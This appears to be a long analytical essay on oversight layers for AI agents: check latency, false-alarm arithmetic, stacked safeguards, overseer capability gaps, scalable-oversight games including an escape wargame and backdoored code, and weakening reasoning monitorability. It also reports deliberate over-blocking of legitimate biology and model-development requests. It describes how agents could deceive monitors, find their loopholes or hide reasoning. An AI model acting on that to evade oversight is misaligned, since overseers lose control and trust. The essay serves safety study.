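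**Working during the check.** An agent can also do harmless work while it waits. *SafePar* (2026), a method for monitoring programs that call one another over a network, includes an example in which an agent may run several planning steps at once but must pass a safety check before each action. If the overseer blocks the deletion of orders_tmp, the agent has wasted only some planning. The danger is misjudging which work is reversible. Even opening a web page can be irreversible, because the address the agent requests can contain a customer's data, and blocking the next step will not retrieve that data from the site's owner.

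**Checking fewer actions.** Codex runs most commands in a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can read files, edit those in a specified folder and run local programs. Auto-review examines only requests to go beyond the sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own use, these made up 720 of 10,000 actions. If each review took five seconds, the agents would wait one hour in total, compared with nearly fourteen if every action were reviewed. Auto-review cannot prevent harm inside the sandbox, such as corrupting project files, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could act there unseen. Claude Code's auto mode skips the check for edits inside the project because users can review them through version control, which records successive versions of the code. Version control is little help with work the user had not yet saved to it.

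The cascade saves time as well as computation because it reasons only about suspicious actions. In auto mode, the first pass answers with a single token and, according to Anthropic, flags 8.5 percent of harmless actions. If the first pass took 0.2 seconds and the reasoning pass took 4, harmless actions would wait an average of 0.2 + 0.085 × 4 = 0.54 seconds, though about one in twelve would wait 4.2 seconds.

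The layer can no longer stop a harmful action that looks harmless on the first pass. On Anthropic's 52 real cases, the first pass alone missed 6.6 percent. The reasoning pass removed most of the false alarms, but it also cleared some actions that the first pass had rightly flagged, which raised the miss rate for the whole system to 17 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the overseer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

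*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) argues that checking every tool call would make its agent noticeably slower. Its guard instead follows a copy of the agent's activity and gives its verdict just before the user receives the final reply. The user waits for only one check, and the guard can still withhold a dangerous answer, but it can't prevent actions the agent has already taken, such as deleting a table or sending an email.

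Checking an agent's work afterwards adds no delay. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews their work within 30 minutes of completion, and that faster monitoring could eventually allow checks before an action. Half an hour may be soon enough to cancel a leaked password or restore a file from a backup, but it is too late to save a deleted file that has no backup or to recall a message that someone has read.

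*AgentGuard* adds rules learned from past failures to the agent's own instructions, so the agent does not wait for a separate verdict. Runs took 3.9 percent longer, and the rate of abnormal runs fell by 61.4 percent. But this is not an oversight layer, because nothing stops an agent that ignores the rules.

### An overseer that needs time to think

All these methods work best when a quick judgement is nearly as good as a slow one. Bengio and colleagues, who designed Scientist AI, expect a real difference between the two. They compare the predictor's direct answers to human intuition, which is fast but can be incoherent and unreliable in unfamiliar situations. Averaging over several sets of explanations should be more accurate but takes longer.

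Running the sets in parallel removes part of the delay. Ten sets that take three seconds each would finish in a little over three seconds instead of 30, provided ten times as much hardware is available at that moment. The reasoning within a set is harder to speed up because later statements may depend on earlier ones, as in a proof. The coding agents in *AgentGuard* take about 840 actions an hour, so a three-second check on every action would add 42 minutes to each hour of work. Checking only 5 percent of the actions would add about two minutes, but a quicker method would have to identify which ones need the check.

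In an earlier proposal, Bengio and colleagues also suggested that a second Scientist AI could guard the first when the stakes are high. If the second had to wait for the first to finish, the check would take even longer.

A developer could set a time limit and have the layer use its direct answer when time runs out, but this would happen in the cases that needed the most thought. The layer could instead withhold a prediction and trigger the fallback, which would turn difficult questions into refusals. The safety argument for Scientist AI gives little guidance on this choice because it does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little computation, which could become more common if reasoning is cut short.

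Nobody has measured how much accuracy Scientist AI would gain from each extra second of reasoning, since no full system exists. In auto mode, the reasoning pass reduced false alarms but increased misses, so extra reasoning does not necessarily improve safety. If slower reasoning did catch more harm, a developer could match the time limit to the action, allowing 30 seconds before the agent deletes a production database and a fraction of a second before a routine web search. The layer would need to classify the action before it started to reason.

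## False alarms and what they cost

Each check delays an agent slightly, but a false alarm can stop its work altogether. Because agents take many actions and few are harmful, even a low false-alarm rate can interrupt a lot of harmless work.

### Rare harms and long tasks

Suppose one action in 100,000 is harmful, and an overseer blocks 90 percent of harmful actions with a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent. Out of a million actions, it would block 9 of the 10 harmful ones and about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about one block in 560 would prevent harm.

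If harm were 100 times as common, the same overseer would stop 900 harmful actions and 4,995 harmless ones, and about one block in seven would be justified. At the lower rate of harm, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.008 percent for one block in ten to be justified.

A layer with 5,000 false alarms may still be worth having. If each false alarm wastes $2 of somebody's time, the total is $10,000. The layer then pays for itself if the nine harmful actions would each have caused more than about $1,100 of damage. Deleting a production database would usually cost more than that, while overwriting a draft email would not.

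Long tasks add a second problem, because the agent risks a false alarm at every step. If the false-alarm rate is f, the task takes n actions and the errors are independent, then:

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − f)^n

In a task of 200 actions, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63 percent if the false-alarm rate per action (f) is 0.5 percent, and 9.5 percent if it is 0.05 percent. The 0.4 percent rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode would give 55 percent. At the pace mentioned earlier, 840 actions an hour, a coding agent would finish such a task in about 14 minutes.

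In practice, the errors are probably not independent. An agent working for a chemical company might set off the same false alarm all day, while one that designs web pages might never set it off. This clustering means that fewer tasks are interrupted than the formula predicts, but the same customers are interrupted repeatedly, and they have the most reason to switch the layer off.

### The blocking rule for Scientist AI

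The false-alarm rate of a predictive overseer would depend partly on how the surrounding code turns its forecasts into blocks. Bengio and colleagues propose a rule based on log-odds. If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. The guardrail withholds an answer when:

log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld ≥ α

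Here α is the threshold, which the designers choose. The table applies the rule to four hypothetical cases.

| Chance of harm if withheld | Chance of harm if released | Rise in log-odds | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 2.3 | 0.0009 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 53% | 2.3 | 43 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.4 | 10 |

Multiplying the odds by ten adds 2.3 to the log-odds, however small the initial risk. With α set at 2, the guardrail would block the first three cases and allow the fourth, although the fourth adds about 11,000 times as much risk as the first. This makes sense if the harm is a catastrophe, since nobody wants an action that makes one ten times likelier. If the harm is a lost spreadsheet, blocking the first case is a nuisance with almost no benefit.

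Another part of the design, called clipping, could prevent such blocks. Log-odds become infinite at a probability of 0 or 1, so Bengio and colleagues replace any probability below a small number ε with ε, and any above 1 − ε with 1 − ε. They do not specify ε. If ε were one in 10,000, both probabilities in the table's first row would become one in 10,000, the rise in log-odds would be zero, and the action would go ahead.

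The choice of ε therefore affects false alarms as much as the choice of α. It also determines which risks the guardrail ignores. With ε at one in 10,000, the guardrail would allow every action like the one in the first row, and a million of those actions would cause about nine extra harmful events. That rate might be acceptable for lost spreadsheets but not for the release of a pathogen, so a developer would probably want a different ε for each kind of harm.

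Uncertainty also causes blocks. Suppose the predictor assigns a 6 percent probability that some program still reads the database table orders_tmp, so that deleting it would destroy data the company needs. The estimated risk is then about 6 percent, as in the second row of the report's table, and the guardrail blocks the deletion. If the predictor had access to the company's code and nothing in it used orders_tmp, the estimate might fall to 0.1 percent and the guardrail would allow the deletion. The block in the first case is due entirely to missing information. Vague rules also create uncertainty that leads to blocks. Bengio and colleagues also advise setting α conservatively to allow for errors in the predictor, which further lowers the risk needed to trigger a block.

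Long tasks make the rule even stricter. The limit α applies to one release at a time, and many small increases in risk could add up, so the design has a second limit for the whole deployment. One option in the paper is to divide that second limit among the releases. If the increases added together, a total allowance of 2.3 spread over 200 actions would leave 0.0115 for each, and the guardrail would block any action that raised the odds of harm by more than about 1.2 percent. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of method to future work.

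The rule depends on withholding being safe, which it may not be for the earlier agent halfway through moving a database. Suppose stopping now has a 20 percent chance of corrupting the records, and running the agent's next command has a 60 percent chance. The command raises the log-odds of corruption by 1.8, so the guardrail allows it if α is 2. If α is 1.5, the guardrail blocks the command and leaves the records half moved. Undoing the transfer might have only a 1 percent risk, but the rule doesn't include that option unless the designers have made it the default.

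The safety theorem also covers only the extra harm from releasing answers rather than withholding them all. It excludes damage caused by mistaken blocks, so a layer could satisfy the theorem and still corrupt databases by stopping agents at the wrong moment.

### Household robots

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much useful work such layers prevent. The researchers connected six oversight layers, some in several versions, to a simulated household robot controlled by a language model. They gave the robot 300 safe instructions and 300 unsafe ones, such as instructions to start a fire. They disguised the unsafe instructions using five kinds of jailbreak. The table gives some of the results with DeepSeek-V3.2 controlling the robot.

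| Oversight layer | Safe tasks blocked | Safe tasks completed | Unsafe instructions that led to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.9% | 41.9% |
| Llama Guard, reads the instruction | 2.7% | 59.2% | 17.7% |
| EMBGuard, reads the robot's plan | 26.8% | 45.2% | 18.2% |
| EMBGuard, reads the plan and a camera image | 18.1% | 50.7% | 27.3% |
| RoboSafe, checks every action | 74.9% | 20.7% | 15.1% |

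RoboSafe, in which a language model reasons about each movement before the robot makes it, had the lowest rate of harm, but it reduced harm by 64 percent and completed tasks by 66 percent. Blocking instructions at random would reduce both by the same proportion, so on this measure RoboSafe was no better than chance. With GPT-4o in control it did slightly better, reducing harm by 88 percent and completed tasks by 83 percent, but it blocked 91 percent of safe instructions. It also made tasks take 4.45 times as long with GPT-4o and 20.4 times as long with DeepSeek.

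Wang and colleagues attribute the false alarms to overly sensitive safety rules written by a language model. Checking every action probably made the problem worse. If a household task takes ten actions, a false-alarm rate of 13 percent per action is enough to stop three tasks in four.

Llama Guard reduced harm by 58 percent and the number of completed tasks by only 4 percent when it read the instruction alone, before the robot had made a plan. When it read the plan instead, it blocked 18.4 percent of safe tasks and let slightly more harm through. Wang and colleagues suggest that a detailed plan contains verbs that look dangerous out of context, as "slice" or "turn on" might. Choosing the right point for the check can therefore reduce false alarms without making the layer less safe.

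Adding a camera image to EMBGuard, by contrast, cut false alarms by about 9 percentage points but raised harm by about the same amount. The results also come from deliberate attacks on a robot, where the danger is often visible in the instruction. Llama Guard's method would do little to stop an agent from deleting the wrong table after an innocent instruction.

### Stacking several overseers

A developer might try to solve the problem by combining overseers, but the effect on false alarms depends on how the developer combines their verdicts. For example, two overseers might make independent errors, each with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and a miss rate of 10 percent.

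| Rule | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Block if either overseer objects | 1.99% | 1% |
| Block only if both object | 0.01% | 19% |

The cascades described earlier mostly resemble the second rule, since a later, more expensive check can clear what the first check flagged. Many chatbots use the first rule, on the theory that one safeguard will catch what another misses.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested that theory with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight chatbot from 2023. The safeguards included a separate guard model, two probes and an instruction reminding the chatbot to refuse harmful requests. Any one of them could block a request. The study measured false refusals with 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones.

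The chatbot alone refused 8 percent of these prompts. With a single safeguard it refused between 8 and 39 percent, and with all seven it refused 83 percent. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, the chatbot with all seven safeguards refused 398.

Testing the safeguards one at a time would have suggested a lower figure of 60 percent, which counts every prompt that at least one safeguard refused on its own. The full stack refused another 23 prompts that no single safeguard had refused. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to safeguards, such as the added instruction, that change how the chatbot produces its answer and so affect the other checks. A developer who tests each layer separately could therefore badly underestimate the finished product's false alarms.

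The full stack provided little more protection than its guard model. Without safeguards, the main attack succeeded 74 percent of the time. The guard model alone reduced this to 3 percent while refusing 26 percent of the harmless prompts. Adding the other six safeguards reduced the attack's success rate to 2 percent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and more than tripled the refusals of harmless prompts.

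Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals than these, because the prompts were chosen to be borderline. But the study shows that the false-alarm rate for one group of users is a poor guide to the rate for another, so a layer that rarely blocks anything in a company's own tests could be unusable for a toxicologist. The researchers had set one of the probes to block 1 percent of general instructions. With that probe in place, the chatbot refused 26 percent of the borderline prompts, 18 points more than it did without it.

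### Claude Fable 5

The largest commercial test of whether customers would tolerate false alarms began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had made generally available. The model's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy its abilities. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered any request that was flagged.

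At launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers rerouted requests in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average and said it had deliberately made them cautious. The figure includes requests that Anthropic meant to block, so it is not a false-alarm rate. It also hides large differences between users. If one session in 50 concerned biology and the classifiers rerouted all of those, the average would rise by only 2 percentage points, but biologists would be unable to use the new model.

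According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, including questions about symptoms and lab results. It knew the high false-alarm rate would frustrate legitimate users, but accepting it let the company start selling the model weeks or months sooner than if it had developed a more precise classifier first.

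Users objected most publicly to Fable 5's limits on help with developing advanced language models, which it at first applied without telling them. After the complaints, Anthropic made the limits visible. A spokesperson apologised, telling Fortune (2026) that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff" and that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent testing organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* says the company's caution is understandable given the model's hacking ability, and that Anthropic is unlikely to abandon its aggressive approach.

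The false alarms then got worse for programmers. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic says the technique exposed nothing dangerous, since weaker models could find the same software flaws.

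In the same announcement, Anthropic explains why it blocks requests it believes are harmless. It sets each classifier to trigger well before a request becomes clearly dangerous, and calls the gap a "safety margin". Someone who finds a minor way around the classifier will usually get only harmless material from inside the margin. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Many of Fable 5's false alarms were therefore a deliberate part of the defence, and better classifiers would not remove them unless Anthropic also narrowed the margin.

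Anthropic later relaxed the restrictions. In August it rewrote the biology classifier's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in its tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. With the next version, Fable 5.1, Claude Code users could expect about 60 percent fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Part of that drop came from Anthropic's decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write code that exploits them. Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards still triggered more often than those on Opus 5.

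The launch figures for Fable 5.1 also give a rough idea of how much the remaining safeguards reduce performance. Anthropic sells the same model with looser safeguards to vetted customers as Claude Mythos 5.1. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent. Fable 5.1 still beat Opus 5, which scored 52.3 percent, so most customers had reason to accept the interruptions. A layer this strict might eliminate the advantage of a developer whose model was only slightly better than its rivals' models.

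### What happens after a block

The cost of a false alarm depends heavily on the fallback. If an answer from the best model is worth $1 to a customer and an answer from a weaker model is worth 80 cents, mistakenly refusing to answer costs the customer $1, and mistakenly switching to the weaker model costs 20 cents. By switching instead of refusing, the developer could tolerate five times as many false alarms for the same total cost.

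Switching still has some less obvious drawbacks. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the user sees a notice, and the conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Even then, the original request remains in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again. The classifiers also read files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can cause a block. Anthropic also charges for requests that the biology classifier blocks before the model has written anything, to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive.

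A weaker model is a sensible fallback when the danger comes from the stronger model's abilities. Opus, for example, may be unable to help with a weapon that Fable could help design. But any model can delete a table, so switching models would not protect orders_tmp. For an agent's own mistakes, the fallback has to either limit what the agent may do, such as letting it rename the table but not delete it, or refer the decision to a person.

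Human approval works well when questions are rare and the person knows the answer, as with orders_tmp. But at the base rate in the first example, reviewers would have to examine about 5,000 harmless actions to find 9 harmful ones. At 30 seconds each, that would take about 42 hours, or more than four and a half hours for each harmful action. Few people would read the five-hundredth request as carefully as the first. If reviewers read only one request in five and approved the rest automatically, they would stop about two of the nine harmful actions. Anthropic compared flagged coding sessions and found that serious harm was more common with manual approval than with auto mode. That is consistent with reviewer fatigue, although the two groups of sessions may have differed in other ways.

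Verified access reduces false alarms by separating users whose requests look alike but carry different risks. Anthropic runs separate programmes for security professionals and life scientists, in which people who pass a check get models with fewer restrictions in their field. The same base-rate calculation applies here. Suppose one virology request in 1,000 from the general public is malicious, compared with one in 100,000 from vetted laboratories. With the overseer from the first example, about one block in seven would be correct for the public and one in 560 for the laboratories, so the same threshold cannot suit both groups.

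Vetting takes time, and it excludes people who have good reasons for wanting access but no institution behind them, such as students. When Fable 5.1 launched, only certain US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1. Anyone who steals a vetted account also gets the looser safeguards. Vetting a person also doesn't prevent accidents, because a trusted engineer's agent is just as likely to delete the wrong table as anyone else's.

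### Who should set the threshold

Let c be the cost of blocking a harmless action, L the loss from allowing a harmful one, and p the probability that a given action is harmful. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c, and allowing has an expected cost of p × L. The two are equal when:

p = c / (c + L)

If a false alarm costs $10 and the harm would cost $100,000, an oversight layer should block any action with more than about a 0.01 percent chance of causing that harm.

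A seller would use the same formula, but suppose it bears the full $10 cost of a false alarm, because annoyed customers leave, and only $5,000 of the loss from a harmful action, because the rest falls on people who cannot make the seller pay. Its best threshold is then 0.2 percent, 20 times the public's. The seller would allow an action with a 0.1 percent chance of harm, because its expected loss of $5 is less than the $10 cost of a false alarm. The public's expected loss from that action is $100, so blocking it is clearly better for the public.

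Sellers can also be too cautious. When the US government restricted Fable 5, Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of sales over a technique that, in its view, gave attackers nothing new. With the threat of another suspension, Anthropic stood to lose more from a miss than the public did, and its stricter classifier gave programmers more false alarms.

Bengio and colleagues treat the acceptable level of harm as a value judgement for people to make, and they assign it to the system's designer. In a commercial product the designer is usually the seller, who is affected differently by errors than everyone else is. Who sets the level should depend on who could be harmed. A company whose agent can damage only its own files should be free to choose its own threshold, since it suffers from both false alarms and missed harms and knows what its files are worth. Where an action could hurt outsiders, somebody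 who represents them should set the highest risk the layer may allow, and the seller or customer should be able to make that limit stricter but not looser.

The two cases are not always easy to tell apart. The database that PocketOS lost belonged to PocketOS, but car rental businesses depended on it. Anyone setting a limit on those businesses' behalf would also need to know how many false alarms and misses a layer produces at each threshold. Anthropic's announcements about Fable 5 mostly give percentage reductions in fallbacks, which are not enough to calculate those numbers.

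## How capable the overseer must be

A well-chosen threshold helps little if the overseer's risk estimates are wrong. An overseer that cannot follow the billing program's code might estimate the risk of deleting orders_tmp at one in a million, and the layer would approve the deletion under almost any threshold. An overseer as capable as the AI it oversees would roughly double the cost of building the system, so developers have good reason to ask whether a less capable one would be enough.

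### The case for matching the agent

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio described two kinds of monitor that companies already use. One is a small classifier trained to predict some type of harm. He said an agent more intelligent than the classifier could find a loophole and defeat it. The other is a full-scale language model, which may be capable enough but can't be trusted to be honest. Bengio compared it to a prison guard who can be corrupted.

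Every neural network makes mistakes, so any overseer would rate some harmful actions as safe. An agent that is only trying to do its job will seldom find these loopholes by accident, but one whose goal the overseer keeps blocking has a reason to look for them, and a more capable agent will search more effectively. Bengio called the completely adversarial case "hopeless" for this reason. The risk is greater if the agent is trained on the overseer's past verdicts, so developers should probably keep them out of its training data.

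A capability gap also matters when the agent isn't trying to cause harm. Suppose an agent rewrites the code that schedules a company's payments to suppliers. The new version passes every test, but it will pay some suppliers twice on the night the clocks go back. An overseer would have to understand the code about as well as a good engineer to foresee this. Bengio and colleagues' original proposal for Scientist AI centers on a world model, which generates theories to explain its data. They expect the system to become more accurate with more computing power. By the same reasoning, an overseer trained with far less computing power than the agent would foresee less.

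Bengio proposes a partial remedy in which the predictor would also estimate how reliable its own answers are, and the layer could reject any action on which the answer was unreliable. This would reduce misses but cause more false alarms. If an overseer blocked the 5 percent of a coding agent's actions that it could not follow, an agent taking 840 actions an hour would be blocked 42 times an hour. A developer whose overseer is cautious but less capable than the agent might therefore first notice the capability gap as lost productivity.

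### Why a weaker overseer might be enough

Judging an answer is often easier than producing it. A proof checker, a short program that only applies fixed rules, can verify a proof that no mathematician could have found. Actions are harder to check than proofs, because an action is safe only if none of its consequences is harmful, and nobody can list them all. A developer could make actions easier to check by having the layer collect evidence that even a small overseer could interpret, such as the results of searching the company's code for any program that reads orders_tmp.

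Specialisation helps too, which is why Bengio expects a guardrail to need less compute than a general agent. An experiment designed for another purpose gives some support for this. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used small models to train larger ones. The small models, which had 1 to 3 billion parameters, had been fine-tuned on particular language tasks. On average they were 4.1 percentage points more accurate at those tasks than models of 7 to 9 billion parameters without that fine-tuning. When the larger models received the same kind of training, they improved by 11.2 points and overtook the small ones. A small specialised model can therefore outperform a larger general one, but only if the larger one has not been trained for the same task.

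Many harmful actions are also easy to recognise. It takes little intelligence to see that a command deletes a production database, and past a certain point more intelligence doesn't help. In most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode had misjudged the user's consent. Asking the user would have settled the matter at far less expense than using a more capable model.

Finally, an overseer may have information that a rival in a fair contest would not. It can read logs, the agent's internal activations and often its chain of thought, the reasoning the agent writes out before acting. If an agent writes "the user only asked about test data, but I'll clear this table as well", the overseer can easily see that it is about to exceed its instructions. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, compared monitors that read the chain of thought with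 monitors that saw only actions. Those that read the reasoning did better in practical settings, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

### Mythos monitoring Mythos

The most capable overseer a leading developer can get is usually a copy of its own best model. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin said that Anthropic seemed to have chosen to monitor Claude Mythos, a model it had restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, with another copy of Mythos. By his reading of Anthropic's documents, the company had tried other models as monitors and preferred Mythos because it was smarter. Wiblin thought it was contradictory to trust Mythos as a monitor while not trusting it to act without one.

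He argued that Scientist AI would be useful even if it were much less intelligent than the agent it oversees, because it would be an independent judge. LawZero would build it very differently, he said, so it might be more likely to flag a problem and less likely to scheme on the agent's behalf. Bengio agreed completely and added that the danger is greatest when companies use AI to do AI research, because a deceptive model could hide flaws in a more powerful successor's code, which people could not fully read.

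Bengio had said earlier that an agent could defeat a less intelligent monitor. That is compatible with his hope that companies will add the predictor to the monitors they already have, since doing so would reduce the risk for a time without removing it. Suppose a copy of the agent, used as its overseer, catches 90 percent of the agent's honest mistakes but none of its deliberate harm, because the copy shares the agent's hidden aim. A weaker, independent overseer catches half of each. If either can block an action, and they miss honest mistakes independently, together they catch 95 percent of the mistakes and 50 percent of the deliberate harm.

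With these made-up numbers, the second overseer would probably appeal more to a company worried that its agent has hidden aims, because the share of deliberate harm it catches would rise from none to half. A company worried only about accidents would raise its catch rate by five percentage points and take on a second set of false alarms.

### Overseers that make the same mistakes

Independent aims are only part of independence. Two models from different companies may still misunderstand the same things, because their developers trained them on much the same text. Goel and colleagues measured this overlap in errors. Their method builds on an older statistic:

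k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here two models agree on a question if both get it right or both get it wrong. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time would agree on 82 percent of questions if their errors were unrelated. If they agree on 90 percent, k is 0.44. When both models have the same error rate e, the share of one model's errors that the other also makes is e + k × (1 − e), or 50 percent in this example. An unrelated overseer would share only 10 percent of the agent's errors. Goel and colleagues refined the statistic to treat two different wrong answers as disagreement and to take the models' stated probabilities into account.

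They applied it to 130 models on two collections of multiple-choice questions, comparing each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and switching to a different network architecture did not appear to remove it.

Oversight does not have to get worse overall when the agent's and overseer's errors become more similar. Suppose each errs 20 percent of the time, with k at 0.2. The overseer shares 36 percent of the agent's errors, so it misses mistakes in 7.2 percent of all cases. If a later pair errs only 5 percent of the time but k has risen to 0.6, the overseer shares 62 percent of the agent's errors, or 3.1 percent of all cases. The overseer catches a smaller share of the agent's errors than before, but the system as a whole is more accurate. However, companies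 tend to give more accurate agents more freedom, so each remaining mistake could do more damage.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade the answers of 39 others to about 8,700 questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct 71 percent of the time and those of the larger Llama-3.1-70B 67 percent. The Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51 percent to Qwen2.5-7B's 41 percent.

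These correlations come from exam questions and old models, so they show only a likely direction for agents. But they do suggest a limit to Wiblin's argument. Scientist AI would have a different training objective, which might well keep it from sharing an agent's aims. But Bengio plans to use the same raw text and the same kind of network, which could leave it with many of the same gaps in knowledge. A version fine-tuned from an ordinary language model would probably share more of them. If neither model has learned that payment software can fail when the clocks change, adding the overseer won't help catch that failure.

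### Four games between unequal models

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight changes with the capability gap. They set up four games between a Guard model, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini model, which tries to get past it.

In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to work out through discussion which other player is the killer. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and the Guard judges which is right. In Backdoor Code, Houdini adds hidden behaviour to a working program and the Guard inspects the result. In Wargames, a role-play, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates events and decides whether the AI escaped.

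The researchers scored the players with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If the Guard's rating in a game is G and Houdini's is H, then:

chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The Guard has a 50 percent chance of winning when the ratings are equal and a 9 percent chance when its rating is 400 points lower. Each model also had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. If two models' general ratings were 400 points apart, people would prefer the higher-rated model's answer about ten times in eleven.

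Engels and colleagues then fitted lines that relate general ratings to skill at each game. They expect models below some level of capability to be unable to play at all. Above that level, they expect skill to rise steadily with capability, then level off once a model plays as well as the game allows. The slope of this rise matters most for oversight because it shows whether extra capability helps the Guard or Houdini more.

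| Game | Effect of greater general capability | Projected oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Guards improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guards improve, Houdinis barely change | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7 percent is hardly better than guessing, so it doesn't make debate an exception. A judge that picked a side at random would be right half the time.

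The percentages describe nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed. Suppose the Guard has a 600-point advantage against an equally capable Houdini, and each extra general point adds one point of skill to both sides. Across a 400-point gap, a single step succeeds 76 percent of the time. If the gap is split into two 200-point steps, each succeeds 91 percent of the time, and both succeed 83 percent of the time. With four steps, the overall success rate falls to 80 percent because there are more chances to fail. Engels and colleagues used whichever number of steps gave the best result, so under their assumptions a single overseer would do no better than the figures in the table.

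The figures are also projections along the fitted lines, and the line for Backdoor Code may exaggerate the danger. In the games the researchers ran, even the strongest Houdinis did not win much more than half the time against the weakest Guards. More capable Houdinis won more often because more of their altered programs worked, but their working programs were no harder to detect than those of weaker Houdinis.

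The games leave out much of what an oversight layer does. The Guard cannot read Houdini's activations, use fixed rules or ask a person. Houdini misbehaves because a prompt instructs it to, and the programs in Backdoor Code are short, whereas a real codebase has many files that affect one another. The Guard always faces an opponent trying to win, so the results don't cover an agent that deletes orders_tmp by mistake and doesn't try to hide it. The win rates also don't measure how often a Guard would interrupt ordinary work.

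In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, greater capability helped the Guard more than it helped Houdini. If that pattern held for real agents, oversight would get easier as a developer upgraded the agent and the overseer together, keeping the gap between them constant. Backdoor Code, the game closest to what coding agents do, showed the opposite pattern.

### Reading an agent's record

*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) tested monitors that read the user's requests, the agent's tool calls and the tools' outputs, but not the agent's reasoning. The monitors rated how suspicious each record of an agent's work was from 1 to 10. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro performed about equally well with a range of basic prompts. Small differences between leading models may therefore matter little, but these three are roughly similar in ability, so the result doesn't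 show how a much weaker model would perform.

The study's score covers only performance at false-alarm rates of up to 20 percent. That is stricter than the usual measure, which covers every possible rate, but users of a coding agent would never accept a rate near 20 percent. Anthropic's auto mode, for example, has a rate of 0.4 percent. Two overseers with the same score could still perform quite differently at the rate a product needs.

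*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tested whether models could find the consequential decisions in long agent records and point to the evidence for them. Even recent monitors, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, had considerable room for improvement. Organising each record around the agent's behaviour and the evidence for it generally helped, but monitors that became better at finding evidence sometimes became worse at interpreting the decision. Better tools might therefore help a weak overseer find the line that deletes orders_tmp, but it could still fail to understand why the line matters.

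### Agents that show less of their reasoning

Much of the case for a weaker overseer depends on its being able to see what the agent is thinking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks this as monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 interviews with experts and warned that the foundations of oversight would probably erode. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected.

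凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the December findings, describes how researchers gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. An overseer that reads an agent's reasoning cannot see steps the agent doesn't write down, and the amount an agent can do without writing it down has grown more than sixfold.

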